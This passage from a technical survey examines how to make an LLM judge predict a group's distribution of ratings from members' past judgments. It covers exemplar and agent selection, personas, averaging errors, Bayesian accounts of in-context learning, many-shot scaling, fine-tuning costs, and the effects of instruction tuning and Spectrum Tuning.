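One prompt per member is the most expensive layout, so a developer may want to use ten members' worth of prompts in place of 500. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025) propose a way to choose them in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*. They call a model with a fixed set of exemplars an agent, and look for a small set of agents such that every person has one that answers much as they do. If $d(h,l)$ is the distance between the answers of person *h* and agent *l*, the quantity to minimise for a set of agents *L* is

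$$g(L)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\min_{l\in L} d(h,l)$$

This is the average distance from each of the *N* people to the nearest agent. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step:

1. For each person, build an agent from a few of their own answers, adding at each step the answer that brings the agent closest to that person on the training questions.
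2. Choose the agent that gives the lowest average distance.
3. Add the agent that lowers the average most, given those already chosen, and repeat until the set is full.

Here are the distances between three imaginary agents and four members.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Agent B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Agent C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

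The method picks B first because B is moderately close to everyone. Adding A or C then lowers the average distance to 1.5. The best pair is A and C, with an average of 1.0, but the method can't find it after starting with B. The loss is limited because each further agent brings a smaller improvement. If the average distance with no agents is 5, the best pair reduces it by 4 and the greedy pair by 3.5. Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best reduction from the same candidates. Compared with agents made from any mixture of people's answers, the guarantee is weaker and depends on how well each agent imitates its own member.

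Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 500 people's answers to a political survey in OpinionQA, using 40 questions to build and choose the agents and 37 new ones to test them. Each agent had one, three or five exemplars. The chosen agents were significantly closer to people on the new questions than the strongest alternative, a greedy choice among randomly assembled agents (p < 0.01). The researchers gave the agents no demographic information and didn't compare them with agents that received only labels, so the test shows the value of choosing exemplars well but not whether exemplars beat labels.

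It also doesn't show that all of an agent's exemplars must come from one person. The researchers tried the methods on school maths questions with six models, comparing each student with the nearest agent and measuring how often one got a question right and the other got it wrong. On average, this happened on 34% of questions for agents built from one student's carefully chosen answers and 33% for agents built greedily from a mixture of different students' answers. It was 35% when one student's answers were chosen at random and 36% when agents were chosen greedily from randomly mixed ones. Three exemplars can hardly convey one person's whole outlook, so taking them all from the same person may matter more in longer prompts.

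The selection takes a lot of computing. Choosing ten agents with three exemplars each for the political survey took about 33 hours on one high-end processor, compared with half an hour when each person's exemplars were picked at random.

To estimate what share of the group would give each rating, a developer needs to weight each chosen agent by the number of members it stands for. Suppose one agent is nearest to 70 of 100 members and rates a reply poor, while a second is nearest to the other 30 and rates it acceptable. Weighting the agents this way gives 70% poor and 30% acceptable, while equal weights give 50/50. Nguyen and colleagues' objective rewards having an agent near every member but doesn't measure whether the pooled shares are right.

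### Profiles written from past answers

Another way to shorten the prompts is to have a model summarise each person's record. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read a person's film reviews, purchases or survey answers and wrote a short profile, or persona. For each demographic group, the researchers used 30 prompts with different profiles to predict the percentage giving each answer to a new question, then averaged the predictions. They compared these averages with predictions from prompts that contained only one attribute, such as "You are male". The table shows the total variation distance between the predictions and the group's real answers when the profiles came from a source other than the survey being predicted.

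| Survey to predict | Bare label | Profiles from six other sources |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.151 | 0.163–0.192 |
| Pew survey, wave 26 | 0.178 | 0.189–0.204 |
| Pew survey, wave 29 | 0.130 | 0.149–0.176 |
| First social science study | 0.323 | 0.309–0.364 |
| Second social science study | 0.204 | 0.203–0.251 |

On the first three surveys, the bare label beat every set of profiles. On the last two, the best profiles were only slightly better. The profiles did poorly partly because the model often guessed people's demographics wrong and put their profiles in the wrong groups, which is why using their true attributes helped. People's shopping also seems to reveal little about their politics.

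Profiles did better when they came from answers to the same survey. The researchers wrote profiles from 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the General Social Survey questions and predicted the answers to the rest. With the true demographics included, profiles beat the label once they drew on at least 40% of the questions, with the largest gain at 80%. In three repetitions with different questions, the distances at 80% were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the label, an average reduction of about 10%. The advantage was greatest for small groups.

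These results fit those from *PRIMEX*, where opinions on one topic hardly helped with another. They suggest that ratings of chatbot replies would steer a judge better than whatever other records a denomination has of its members. But the profiles are summaries, so the study can't show whether the raw answers would have worked better.

### What averaging keeps and loses

A pooled estimate can be much better than the individual predictions it combines. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, had models predict the later answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. GPT-5.4's results on the panel's regular questionnaires are below, with distances given as Jensen–Shannon values (lower is better).

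| Information about each person | Exact answers correct | Distance from the real spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a profile based on past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, with the most relevant past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Compared with prompts that gave only background facts, prompts with past answers raised individual accuracy by only 2.4 points but cut the distance from the real spread of answers by 18%. Mistakes about individuals don't affect the average if they cancel out. Suppose 70 of 100 members would reject a reply and 30 would accept it. A judge that mistakes 12 rejecters for accepters and 12 accepters for rejecters is wrong about 24 people but still reports the correct 70/30 split.

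Mistakes that all go the same way don't cancel out. If the judge classifies every rejecter correctly but mistakes 12 accepters for rejecters, it is wrong about only half as many people and reports 82/18. More prompts won't fix this. Real errors may well go in this direction. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of systems that predict individual raters' judgments, using a large collection of datasets. The systems generally did better for people who tend to agree with others. Jia and colleagues likewise found the lowest accuracy for people with rare patterns of answers. A pooled estimate is therefore likely to understate the size of a minority, even if the developer samples the group's members fairly.

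Asking for only one answer per member causes a similar loss. If each of 100 members has a 60% chance of rating a reply poor, the most likely answer for each member is "poor", and the pooled result is 100% poor. Averaging the probabilities gives 60%. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a large difference of this kind on General Social Survey questions. The divergence from people's real answers was 0.011 to 0.023 when models stated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

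Averaging also discards the relationships between each member's answers. A developer can keep the individual predictions, but these relationships are much less reliable in them than the share of members who give each answer. When Jia and colleagues clustered real and simulated respondents by their answers, the two sets of clusters agreed no better than chance in nearly every test.

When a judge predicts one member's ratings of several new replies, it can predict each rating separately from the member's real ratings, which may miss links between the new ratings, or it can add each predicted rating to the prompt before predicting the next. Wu and Xiao compared the two approaches on sets of three survey questions. Adding predicted answers made the combinations of answers no more realistic in two sets and less realistic in the third. Reversing the order of the predicted questions changed the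 simulated population in both sets where they tried it.

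## How gains change as exemplars are added

The experiments on opinions and text ratings used between one and about 35 real judgments per prompt, although a million-token window has room for thousands. Whether adding more is worthwhile depends on how quickly the benefit of each further exemplar shrinks. In theory it shrinks fast, unless the model starts with strong and mistaken assumptions about the group. On general tasks, accuracy has often kept rising into the hundreds or thousands of exemplars, but mainly when there were dozens of possible labels.

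### An idealised judge

Suppose a judge expects members to approve of 80% of replies about assisted dying, and they really approve of 30%. Suppose also that the judge holds this expectation as firmly as if it had already seen 10 ratings. By Bayes' rule, its estimate after *n* exemplars is

$$\hat p=\frac{w_0\,p_0+n\,\bar y}{w_0+n}$$

where $p_0$ is the share it expected, $w_0$ is the weight of that expectation in ratings, and $\bar y$ is the share of exemplars in which a member approved. With five exemplars the average estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3) / 15, or 63%.

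| Exemplars | Estimate, expectation worth 10 ratings | Estimate, expectation worth 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 63% | 78% |
| 20 | 47% | 72% |
| 50 | 38% | 63% |
| 200 | 32% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 32% |

In the middle column, the first five exemplars move the estimate by about 3.3 points each, and those between the 50th and the 200th move it by 0.04 each. The first halving of the error takes as many exemplars as the judge's initial expectation is worth, and each later halving takes twice as many as the one before. An expectation given ten times the weight needs ten times as many exemplars, so the judge in the right-hand column needs 2,000 to reduce its error by the same proportion as the judge in the middle column does with 200.

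Gains can therefore flatten at different points in two studies just because their models started with different predictions. No number of exemplars will improve a judge that already predicts 30% approval. This may be why five exemplars barely changed GPT-4's estimates on American political questions.

The figures in the table are averages. Any particular 20 members may be unusually strict or lenient, which typically moves the estimate about 7 points either way with the lighter expectation. With 200 exemplars, the estimate typically moves about 3 points.

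### Learning what kind of group it is

Exemplars are seldom about the reply the judge has to rate. Ratings of other replies help indirectly, by showing what the group is like.

Say the judge knows of two kinds of denomination and considers them equally likely. Strict ones reject 70% of replies in general and would reject the new reply 60% of the time. Lenient ones reject 40% in general and would reject the new reply 20% of the time. With no exemplars, the judge predicts 40% rejection. Each rejection among the exemplars multiplies the odds that the denomination is strict by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each acceptance multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. After ten exemplars with seven rejections, the odds are

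$$1.75^{7}\times 0.5^{3}\approx 6.3$$

That is an 86% chance that the denomination is strict, which raises the prediction for the new reply to 55%. After 20 exemplars with 14 rejections it is 59%, and more exemplars of this sort can never raise it above 60%. If the real figure is 75%, because this denomination is unlike either kind the judge has learned, the prediction stays at least 15 points too low, and only exemplars closer to the new reply can close that gap.

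*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps of this inference. It described four types of film viewer to seven models and showed them up to 50 ratings by one person, with the titles and genres replaced by codes. The models had to identify the person's type and predict their rating of another film. The table gives the total variation distance between the models' probabilities and the correct Bayesian ones.

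| Model | Which type of viewer | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The larger models were better at recognising the viewer but worse at predicting the rating. No model could have matched the Bayesian answer exactly, because the prompt gave only each type's average ratings and the calculation used their full spread. When Samanta and colleagues told a model which type it had picked as most likely, some predictions improved, but the gains were modest and uneven. All seven models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are a couple of years old. A developer could still try having the judge describe the group before rating the reply.

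### Do language models follow the curve?

If a model is choosing between two ways of answering, gains needn't be largest at the start. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exemplars of a persona's answers to yes-or-no questions about itself. The model's chance of answering as the persona would rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The curve fitted

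$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of exemplars, *b* is the model's starting inclination, and γ and α describe how fast evidence builds up. With imaginary values of −4, 1 and 0.5, the model answers as the persona 2% of the time with no exemplars, 12% with four, 50% with 16 and 98% with 64. A developer who stopped at four would conclude that exemplars hardly work.

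Every exemplar in that experiment agreed with the persona, and the researchers chose personas that a model should be able to copy almost perfectly within 128 exemplars. Real members of a denomination contradict one another, so each added exemplar should provide less evidence about the denomination, and gains should rise more slowly.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula with the same arithmetic as the two denominations above:

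$$P(n)=\frac{P_+^{\,Kn+1}\rho_+ + P_-^{\,Kn+1}\rho_-}{P_+^{\,Kn}\rho_+ + P_-^{\,Kn}\rho_-}$$

Here *P*(*n*) is the probability the model gives to the right answer after *n* exemplars. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of an exemplar under the right task and under the alternatives, $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the model's prior probabilities for each, and *K* is how much it learns from one exemplar. Arora and colleagues fitted this law and three non-Bayesian curves to the results of seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. They conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, which is a much weaker claim than that the models learn that way.

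When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest more accurately than the others did, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 to 0.114. Such a forecast would help a developer with 20 ratings decide whether to pay for 400, but the result comes from very small models trained on artificial text.

Experiments also provide direct evidence against the Bayesian account. If a Bayesian judge predicts 60% "poor", draws an imaginary rating from its own prediction and adds it to the prompt, its new prediction will on average still be 60%, because it has learned nothing. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found violations of this rule in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. So the formula for the idealised judge is a rough guide to the shape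 of the gains and shouldn't be used to calculate how many members to ask.

### How much one exemplar counts

The formula gives every exemplar the same weight. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that small models weight exemplars unequally. They told models how biased a coin was, or showed them a series of flips, and measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. Base models largely ignored the stated bias. Three flips improved the predictions noticeably, but even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

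One reason may be that the models give earlier examples less weight. In the formula that best fitted a coin-flip test, each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ, so the total weight can never exceed that of 1/(1 − γ) flips. The factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models, so the limit was between about 1.4 and 11 flips. A judge that weighted exemplars this way would in effect rate by the last dozen members in the prompt at most. But the coin's bias changed halfway through the test, which makes some discounting of earlier flips sensible, and none of the eight models had more than about 8 billion parameters.

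Newer and larger models use more of the evidence in a prompt, though how much depends on how it is presented. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted as. For a perfect reasoner, this would be 64 in either form. Across nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the written-out tosses counted as 20 to 53 new ones and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

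For a judge, the equivalent of the summary is a group-share exemplar such as "29 of 64 members rated this reply poor". These results suggest that a model might treat it as the opinion of 9 people or of 151. Where new exemplars were placed also mattered. For three of the models, 16 further tosses had almost no effect when they continued the old line of results, but had the proper effect when they started a new line.

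Most of this went away when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether summarized or written out. They also followed their written total when they had miscounted, so a developer should have software do the counting. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out tosses.

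Coin tosses are much simpler than ratings of replies, but models also differ on harder evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how far 16 pieces of scientific evidence moved various models towards the correct conclusion. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5 and about 2.7 for a Qwen3 model, which would raise an even chance to 58% and 73% respectively. A curve measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will respond.

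The apparent source of the evidence can also affect how much a model changes its preference. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models kept between 20% and 65% of their initial preference (measured in log-probabilities) once the prompt gave evidence for a particular answer. One of them, Gemma-4-E4B, kept 60% when the evidence came as a sentence from the user and none when it came as the output of a software tool. An easy experiment could test whether members' ratings would have more influence if the prompt presented them as a tool's output.

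### Thousands of exemplars on general tasks

GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens usually limited prompts to about 32 exemplars. In *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) built two small models that accepted much longer prompts and tested up to 2,000 exemplars on ten language tasks. On average, accuracy was highest at about 12,000 tokens.

Longer context windows soon allowed tests on stronger models. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to hundreds or thousands of exemplars on tasks including reasoning and translation. More exemplars generally helped, but *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes in its account of their work that the largest number was not always best.

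*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) covers five tasks in which a model sorts short texts into 6 to 151 categories, such as customers' reasons for contacting a bank. Going from 10 to 1,000 exemplars raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average, and on some tasks accuracy was still rising after 2,000.

The choice and order of exemplars generally mattered less in long prompts than in short ones. On the banking task, choosing exemplars by similarity beat random choice by 51.5 points with one exemplar and by 4.9 points with 1,500. Shuffling 1,000 exemplars changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. Grouping exemplars by label, however, became more harmful as exemplars were added. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 exemplars this way, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. A developer who puts all the replies rated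 "poor" first and all those rated "good" last might see a similar drop.

These gains are probably larger than a judge would get. With 151 categories, a model needs hundreds of exemplars to see each label a few times, but for a judge choosing between poor, acceptable and good, a few exemplars can cover all three labels. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 exemplars of the 151-category task, accuracy levelled off early, and part of the improvement came from the models no longer inventing labels.

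### Finding the right exemplar or using them all

A long prompt can help because the model copies the labels of a few exemplars that resemble the new case, or because it learns something from the whole set. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) separated these effects in a benchmark called ManyICLBench. They measured performance after removing the 10% of exemplars most similar to each new case, and again after removing only the least similar 10%, then divided the second score by the first. If a model scores 56% without the most similar exemplars and 70% without the least similar, the ratio is 1.25, which means it relies on finding matches. A ratio near 1 means that no particular exemplars matter much.

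Text classification tasks had high ratios, while mathematics, summarising and most puzzles had ratios near 1. On two of the classification tasks, using only the most similar tenth of the exemplars worked almost as well as using all of them. The table gives average scores for two of the twelve models at different prompt lengths.

| Model and type of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
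|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, finding similar exemplars | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, using all exemplars | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2 72B, finding similar exemplars | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B, using all exemplars | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

When the models could look for a matching example in the prompt, longer prompts doubled their scores. When they had to use all the examples, the largest gain was about 3 points, and many of the twelve models' scores were already declining at 16,000 tokens.

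Zou and colleagues left a dataset of emotion labels out of this sorting because it was subjective, so their results don't directly answer the question for group judgments. The answer probably depends on the layout of the prompt. A group-share exemplar already contains the percentages for a case, so one exemplar about a very similar reply may be nearly enough. With member exemplars, no single rating reveals the group's shares, and the judge has to weigh many conflicting ratings. That resembles the second type of task, where length helped least. A developer can check this by running the same removal test on real ratings.

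### Newer results

The limits of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current models with million-token windows. Even so, a model may not benefit from all the exemplars it can accept. In later tests on small models, gains still stopped well before the window was full. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of science questions correctly with 256 exemplars and 73% with 512. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy at deciding whether a sentence answers a question peaked at 78%, also with 256. Llama's accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical, the closest of these tasks to a yes-or-no rating, stayed between 50% and 60% regardless of the number of exemplars.

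Sometimes a model fails to use much of the information in its exemplars. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares models on tables of data with between 8 and 512 exemplars. On one dataset, a Qwen model's accuracy was 61% with 8 exemplars and 60% with 512, while a random forest, a conventional statistical method, went from 60% to 91%. The researchers' own language model, which had extra training in learning from many exemplars, went from 56% to 84%. On another dataset, it gained only 6 points, while the random forest gained 45. So if a judge without this training doesn't improve as members' ratings are added, the ratings may still contain useful information that the judge can't use.

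Including members' reasons with their ratings fills the context window much sooner. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), a geometry exemplar with its worked solution could be about 30 times as long as a short banking query with its label, and the main tests used at most 128 exemplars. A member's explanation of a rating is shorter than a geometry proof, but a developer may still have to choose between a few hundred ratings with explanations and a few thousand without.

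### Shot counts side by side

Few studies of opinions or ratings varied the number of exemplars, and those that did stayed low.

| Study | What the model predicted | Exemplars compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | A person's opinions | 3, 8 and up to 16 | 3 nearly as good as 8; the 8 most relevant better than all |
| Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues | A person's opinions | 0 and 9 | Accuracy up 2.8 points |
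| Zhao and colleagues | A group's opinions | 0 and 15 or 20 | Worse with exemplars |
| Jaggi and colleagues | A person's toxicity ratings | 0 and up to 19 | Error down about 7% |
| Sorensen and Choi | A person's ratings of texts | 1 and about 16 to 35 | Better on all eight measures |
| Bigelow and colleagues | A persona's answers | Up to 128 | Slow, then fast, then level |
| *AdapShot* | Correct answers | Up to 1,024 | Often best near 256 |
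| Bertsch and colleagues | Correct categories | Up to about 2,000 | Still rising on some tasks |

Meister and colleagues used five exemplars throughout, and so did *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which showed models a country's percentages for five survey questions.

In these studies, a single prompt contained at most 20 real judgments for opinions and values (Zhao and colleagues; Wei and Zhu) and at most about 35 for ratings of texts. Larger tests may exist. Profiles built from survey answers drew on more, up to 80% of a survey's questions, but the judge read only a summary of the answers.

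The early flattening in Hwang and colleagues' results is weak evidence that 200 exemplars would add nothing, because their larger set differed from the smaller ones in relevance as well as size, and their model was old. The rise in Bertsch and colleagues' results is equally weak evidence that a judge would keep improving, because their tasks have correct answers and many labels. A developer with 400 ratings can settle the question for one judge and one group by holding back 80 ratings, trying 5, 20, 80 and 320 of the others as exemplars, and comparing the judge's predictions with the 80 held back. Each smaller set should be a random subset of the next, so that only the number changes, and repeating the test with several random draws would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

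### Long prompts or fine-tuning

Thousands of ratings are also enough to fine-tune a model, which puts the cost at the start. The developer pays once for training, and each verdict then needs only the new reply and short instructions. If fine-tuning costs *F*, and a verdict costs $c_{\text{long}}$ with exemplars in the prompt and $c_{\text{short}}$ without them, fine-tuning is cheaper after

$$N=\frac{F}{c_{\text{long}}-c_{\text{short}}}$$

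verdicts. The table assumes that fine-tuning costs $600, that tokens cost $10 per million before and after it, and that providers charge a tenth of the price for exemplars they have recently processed. The first and last of these are only illustrations.

| Prompt | Cost per verdict | Verdicts before fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate ratings, 300,000 tokens | $3.00 | 200 |
| The same, recently processed | $0.30 | 2,000 |
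| Group shares for 20 cases, 3,700 tokens | $0.04 | About 18,000 |

For 10,000 replies, fine-tuning costs less than either version of the long prompt but more than the short one. A long prompt is therefore worth using only if it is much more accurate than a short one. As a compromise, *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes using the same large random set of exemplars for every case and adding a few similar to the case being judged at the end, so that the provider can reuse its processing of the large set.

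Neither prompting nor fine-tuning is clearly more accurate. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, prompting generally beat fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights when there was little data. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best results eventually, but only with far more examples than a prompt could hold. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may still be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the cost of each answer matters most.

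On opinion data, fine-tuning beat prompting in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' models did worse after fine-tuning than when given only the country's name.

A fine-tuned judge also represents one group at one point in time. Covering ten denominations would take ten training runs and ten models to maintain, unless one model learned them all, and adding new ratings would mean training again. With exemplars in the prompt, the developer only has to change the ratings, and can remove those of a member who has withdrawn consent.

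## Why instruction-tuned models follow exemplars less closely

Developers usually pick an instruction-tuned model as a judge because it follows directions and answers in the requested format. But in tests on small models, instruction tuning often made exemplars less effective on questions that people answer differently, and it harmed the models' probabilities far more than their choice of answer. Frontier models do learn from people's past judgments, but their developers don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't check how much instruction tuning has weakened this ability.

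### Reminding a model and overriding it

If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, the exemplars only show the model which task to do, because it can already translate. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this capability elicitation.

Steering a judge with the denomination's ratings is harder, because the judge may by default rate a balanced reply on assisted dying as good when most members would rate it poor. The information needed for the right prediction is only in the prompt, and the exemplars have to override the judge's default. Sorensen and colleagues call a model's ability to adapt like this "in-context steerability". The model must first treat several answers as possible, then shift its probabilities by the right amount as it reads the exemplars. A model with a very strong default fails the first requirement, like the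 idealised judge whose initial expectation carried as much weight as 100 ratings.

### What instruction tuning changed

Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources to measure steerability. Many involve predicting one person's survey answers or ratings from that person's other answers, and some involve draws from a random distribution. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying three prompt formats with the instruction-tuned models and keeping the best result. They also ran the experiment on eight datasets that test general skills, such as answering science questions and reading comprehension.

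| Tasks | Comparisons | Accuracy lower after instruction tuning | No significant change | Accuracy higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General skills | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(In each row, the published counts add up to one less than the total.) The instruction-tuned models could still use exemplars that showed them which skill to apply. They did worse mainly when they had to learn something new from the exemplars. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains a model to do.

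The results for individuals' World Values Survey answers show what kind of damage this was. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's real answer. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. Lower is better for both. The "Spectrum-tuned" rows give the results for the researchers' own remedy.

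| Model | Version | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 41.1% | 1.74 | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 4.35 | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3% | 1.48 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 41.6% | 1.57 | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 1.76 | 0.024 |
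| | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7% | 1.42 | 0.005 |

Instruction tuning lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points, but it made calibration error about 15 times as large for Gemma and 10 times as large for Qwen. Gemma's loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the probability it typically gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Llama's probabilities worsened much less, so the harm depends on how a developer does the tuning.

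This kind of damage shows up in loss but not in accuracy. Suppose members split 60/30/10 over poor, acceptable and good. A judge that gives 60/30/10 and a judge that gives 98/1/1 are both right about 60% of members, but their average losses are 0.90 and 1.85 respectively.

These experiments took predictions from the probabilities models assigned to each answer, the method that suits instruction-tuned models least. Meister and colleagues got much better results by having such models state percentages, so a developer may be able to avoid much of the calibration problem that way. The choice of method can't explain the losses in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer a model picks.

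The prompts were also short, at most 1,024 tokens each. That was enough for up to 21 survey answers but only three chatbot comparisons, and the scores are averages over all exemplar counts up to those limits. A strong default matters most when there are few exemplars, so the results don't show whether the instruction-tuned models would catch up with several hundred exemplars.

Some of the deficit appears before a model sees any exemplars. Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description of the people who had rated the books in Meister and colleagues' study. Instruction tuning raised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Gemma's ratings and the real ones from 0.063 to 0.328. A poor score with exemplars may therefore partly reflect a bad starting point rather than a failure to learn from the exemplars.

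### Possible causes

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives models very strong defaults or relies too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few instructions in three common instruction-tuning datasets depended on other text in the prompt, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight.

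Reinforcement learning adds a more mechanical cause. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving far from its starting point. If one view always earns Δ more reward than another, the best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of the favoured view by

$$e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where β is higher when the penalty is weaker. With imaginary values of 50 for β and 0.1 for Δ, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, and a model that started at 50/50 ends at more than 99/1. A small difference in reward becomes near certainty.

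### Training a model to use exemplars

Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and has these steps:

1. Collect many answers from one person, or many items from one source, and add a short description of the task.
2. Put the answers in random order and string them together, each after its question.
3. Train the model to predict the text, but count only its errors on the answers. Errors on the description and the questions don't count.
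4. In a fifth of the sequences, leave out the description. The first answer then doesn't count either, because the model has nothing to predict it from.
5. Go through the data only once, which encourages the model to learn how answers are distributed instead of memorising them.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of people's answers. For each later answer it can also use the earlier ones, so it learns to update its predictions. Because the order is random, it learns that an exemplar's position carries no information. Training used about 38,800 sequences and took 16 to 30 hours on four processors.

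They tested the tuned models on sources not in the training data. Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning reduced the loss on multiple-choice answers in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in three, stayed the same in ten and fell in two. The largest fall was Llama's, from 42% to 33%, on a task about simulated travellers' choice of flights. On free-text answers, Spectrum Tuning matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons. So compared with a base model, it mainly improves the probabilities and seldom raises accuracy.

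Spectrum tuning also made models more likely to give a permitted answer. When a prompt contained only a description, the base models put about half of their probability on permitted answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% on them.

The researchers also applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models. Before this, the instruction-tuned models' multiple-choice loss was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models, compared with 1.19 times for the base models. Afterward, it was 1.08 times. Instruction tuning had apparently suppressed the models' ability to use exemplars without destroying it.

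Training with exemplars may matter more than whose answers they contain. When Sorensen and colleagues replaced the training data with the same amount of data from tasks with correct answers, the loss on multiple-choice questions with exemplars didn't change. But when the models had only a description, their answers were further from the real distributions. Training on human variation seems to help most with matching the spread of people's answers.

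*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a related remedy, in which models train on sequences of choices by a simulated user whose preferences they must infer. Simple classifiers recovered far more of the target information from the fine-tuned models' internal activity than from the starting model's. This suggests the training added an ability the starting model largely lacked.

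Spectrum Tuning has drawbacks for a judge. Gemma scored 81% on a test of following precise instructions after ordinary instruction tuning but 41% after Spectrum Tuning, so a Spectrum-tuned judge may not follow a long set of rating rules. It will also imitate any exemplars it receives, including harmful ones. No model in these tests had more than 14 billion parameters, and Sorensen and Choi's contest entry showed that the extra training doesn't help on every dataset.

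### What one-sided training does

Released instruction-tuned models differ from their base versions in many ways, so it is hard to tell which part of the training makes them follow exemplars less closely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) isolated one possible cause by training models towards one side of a value dispute and testing them during training.

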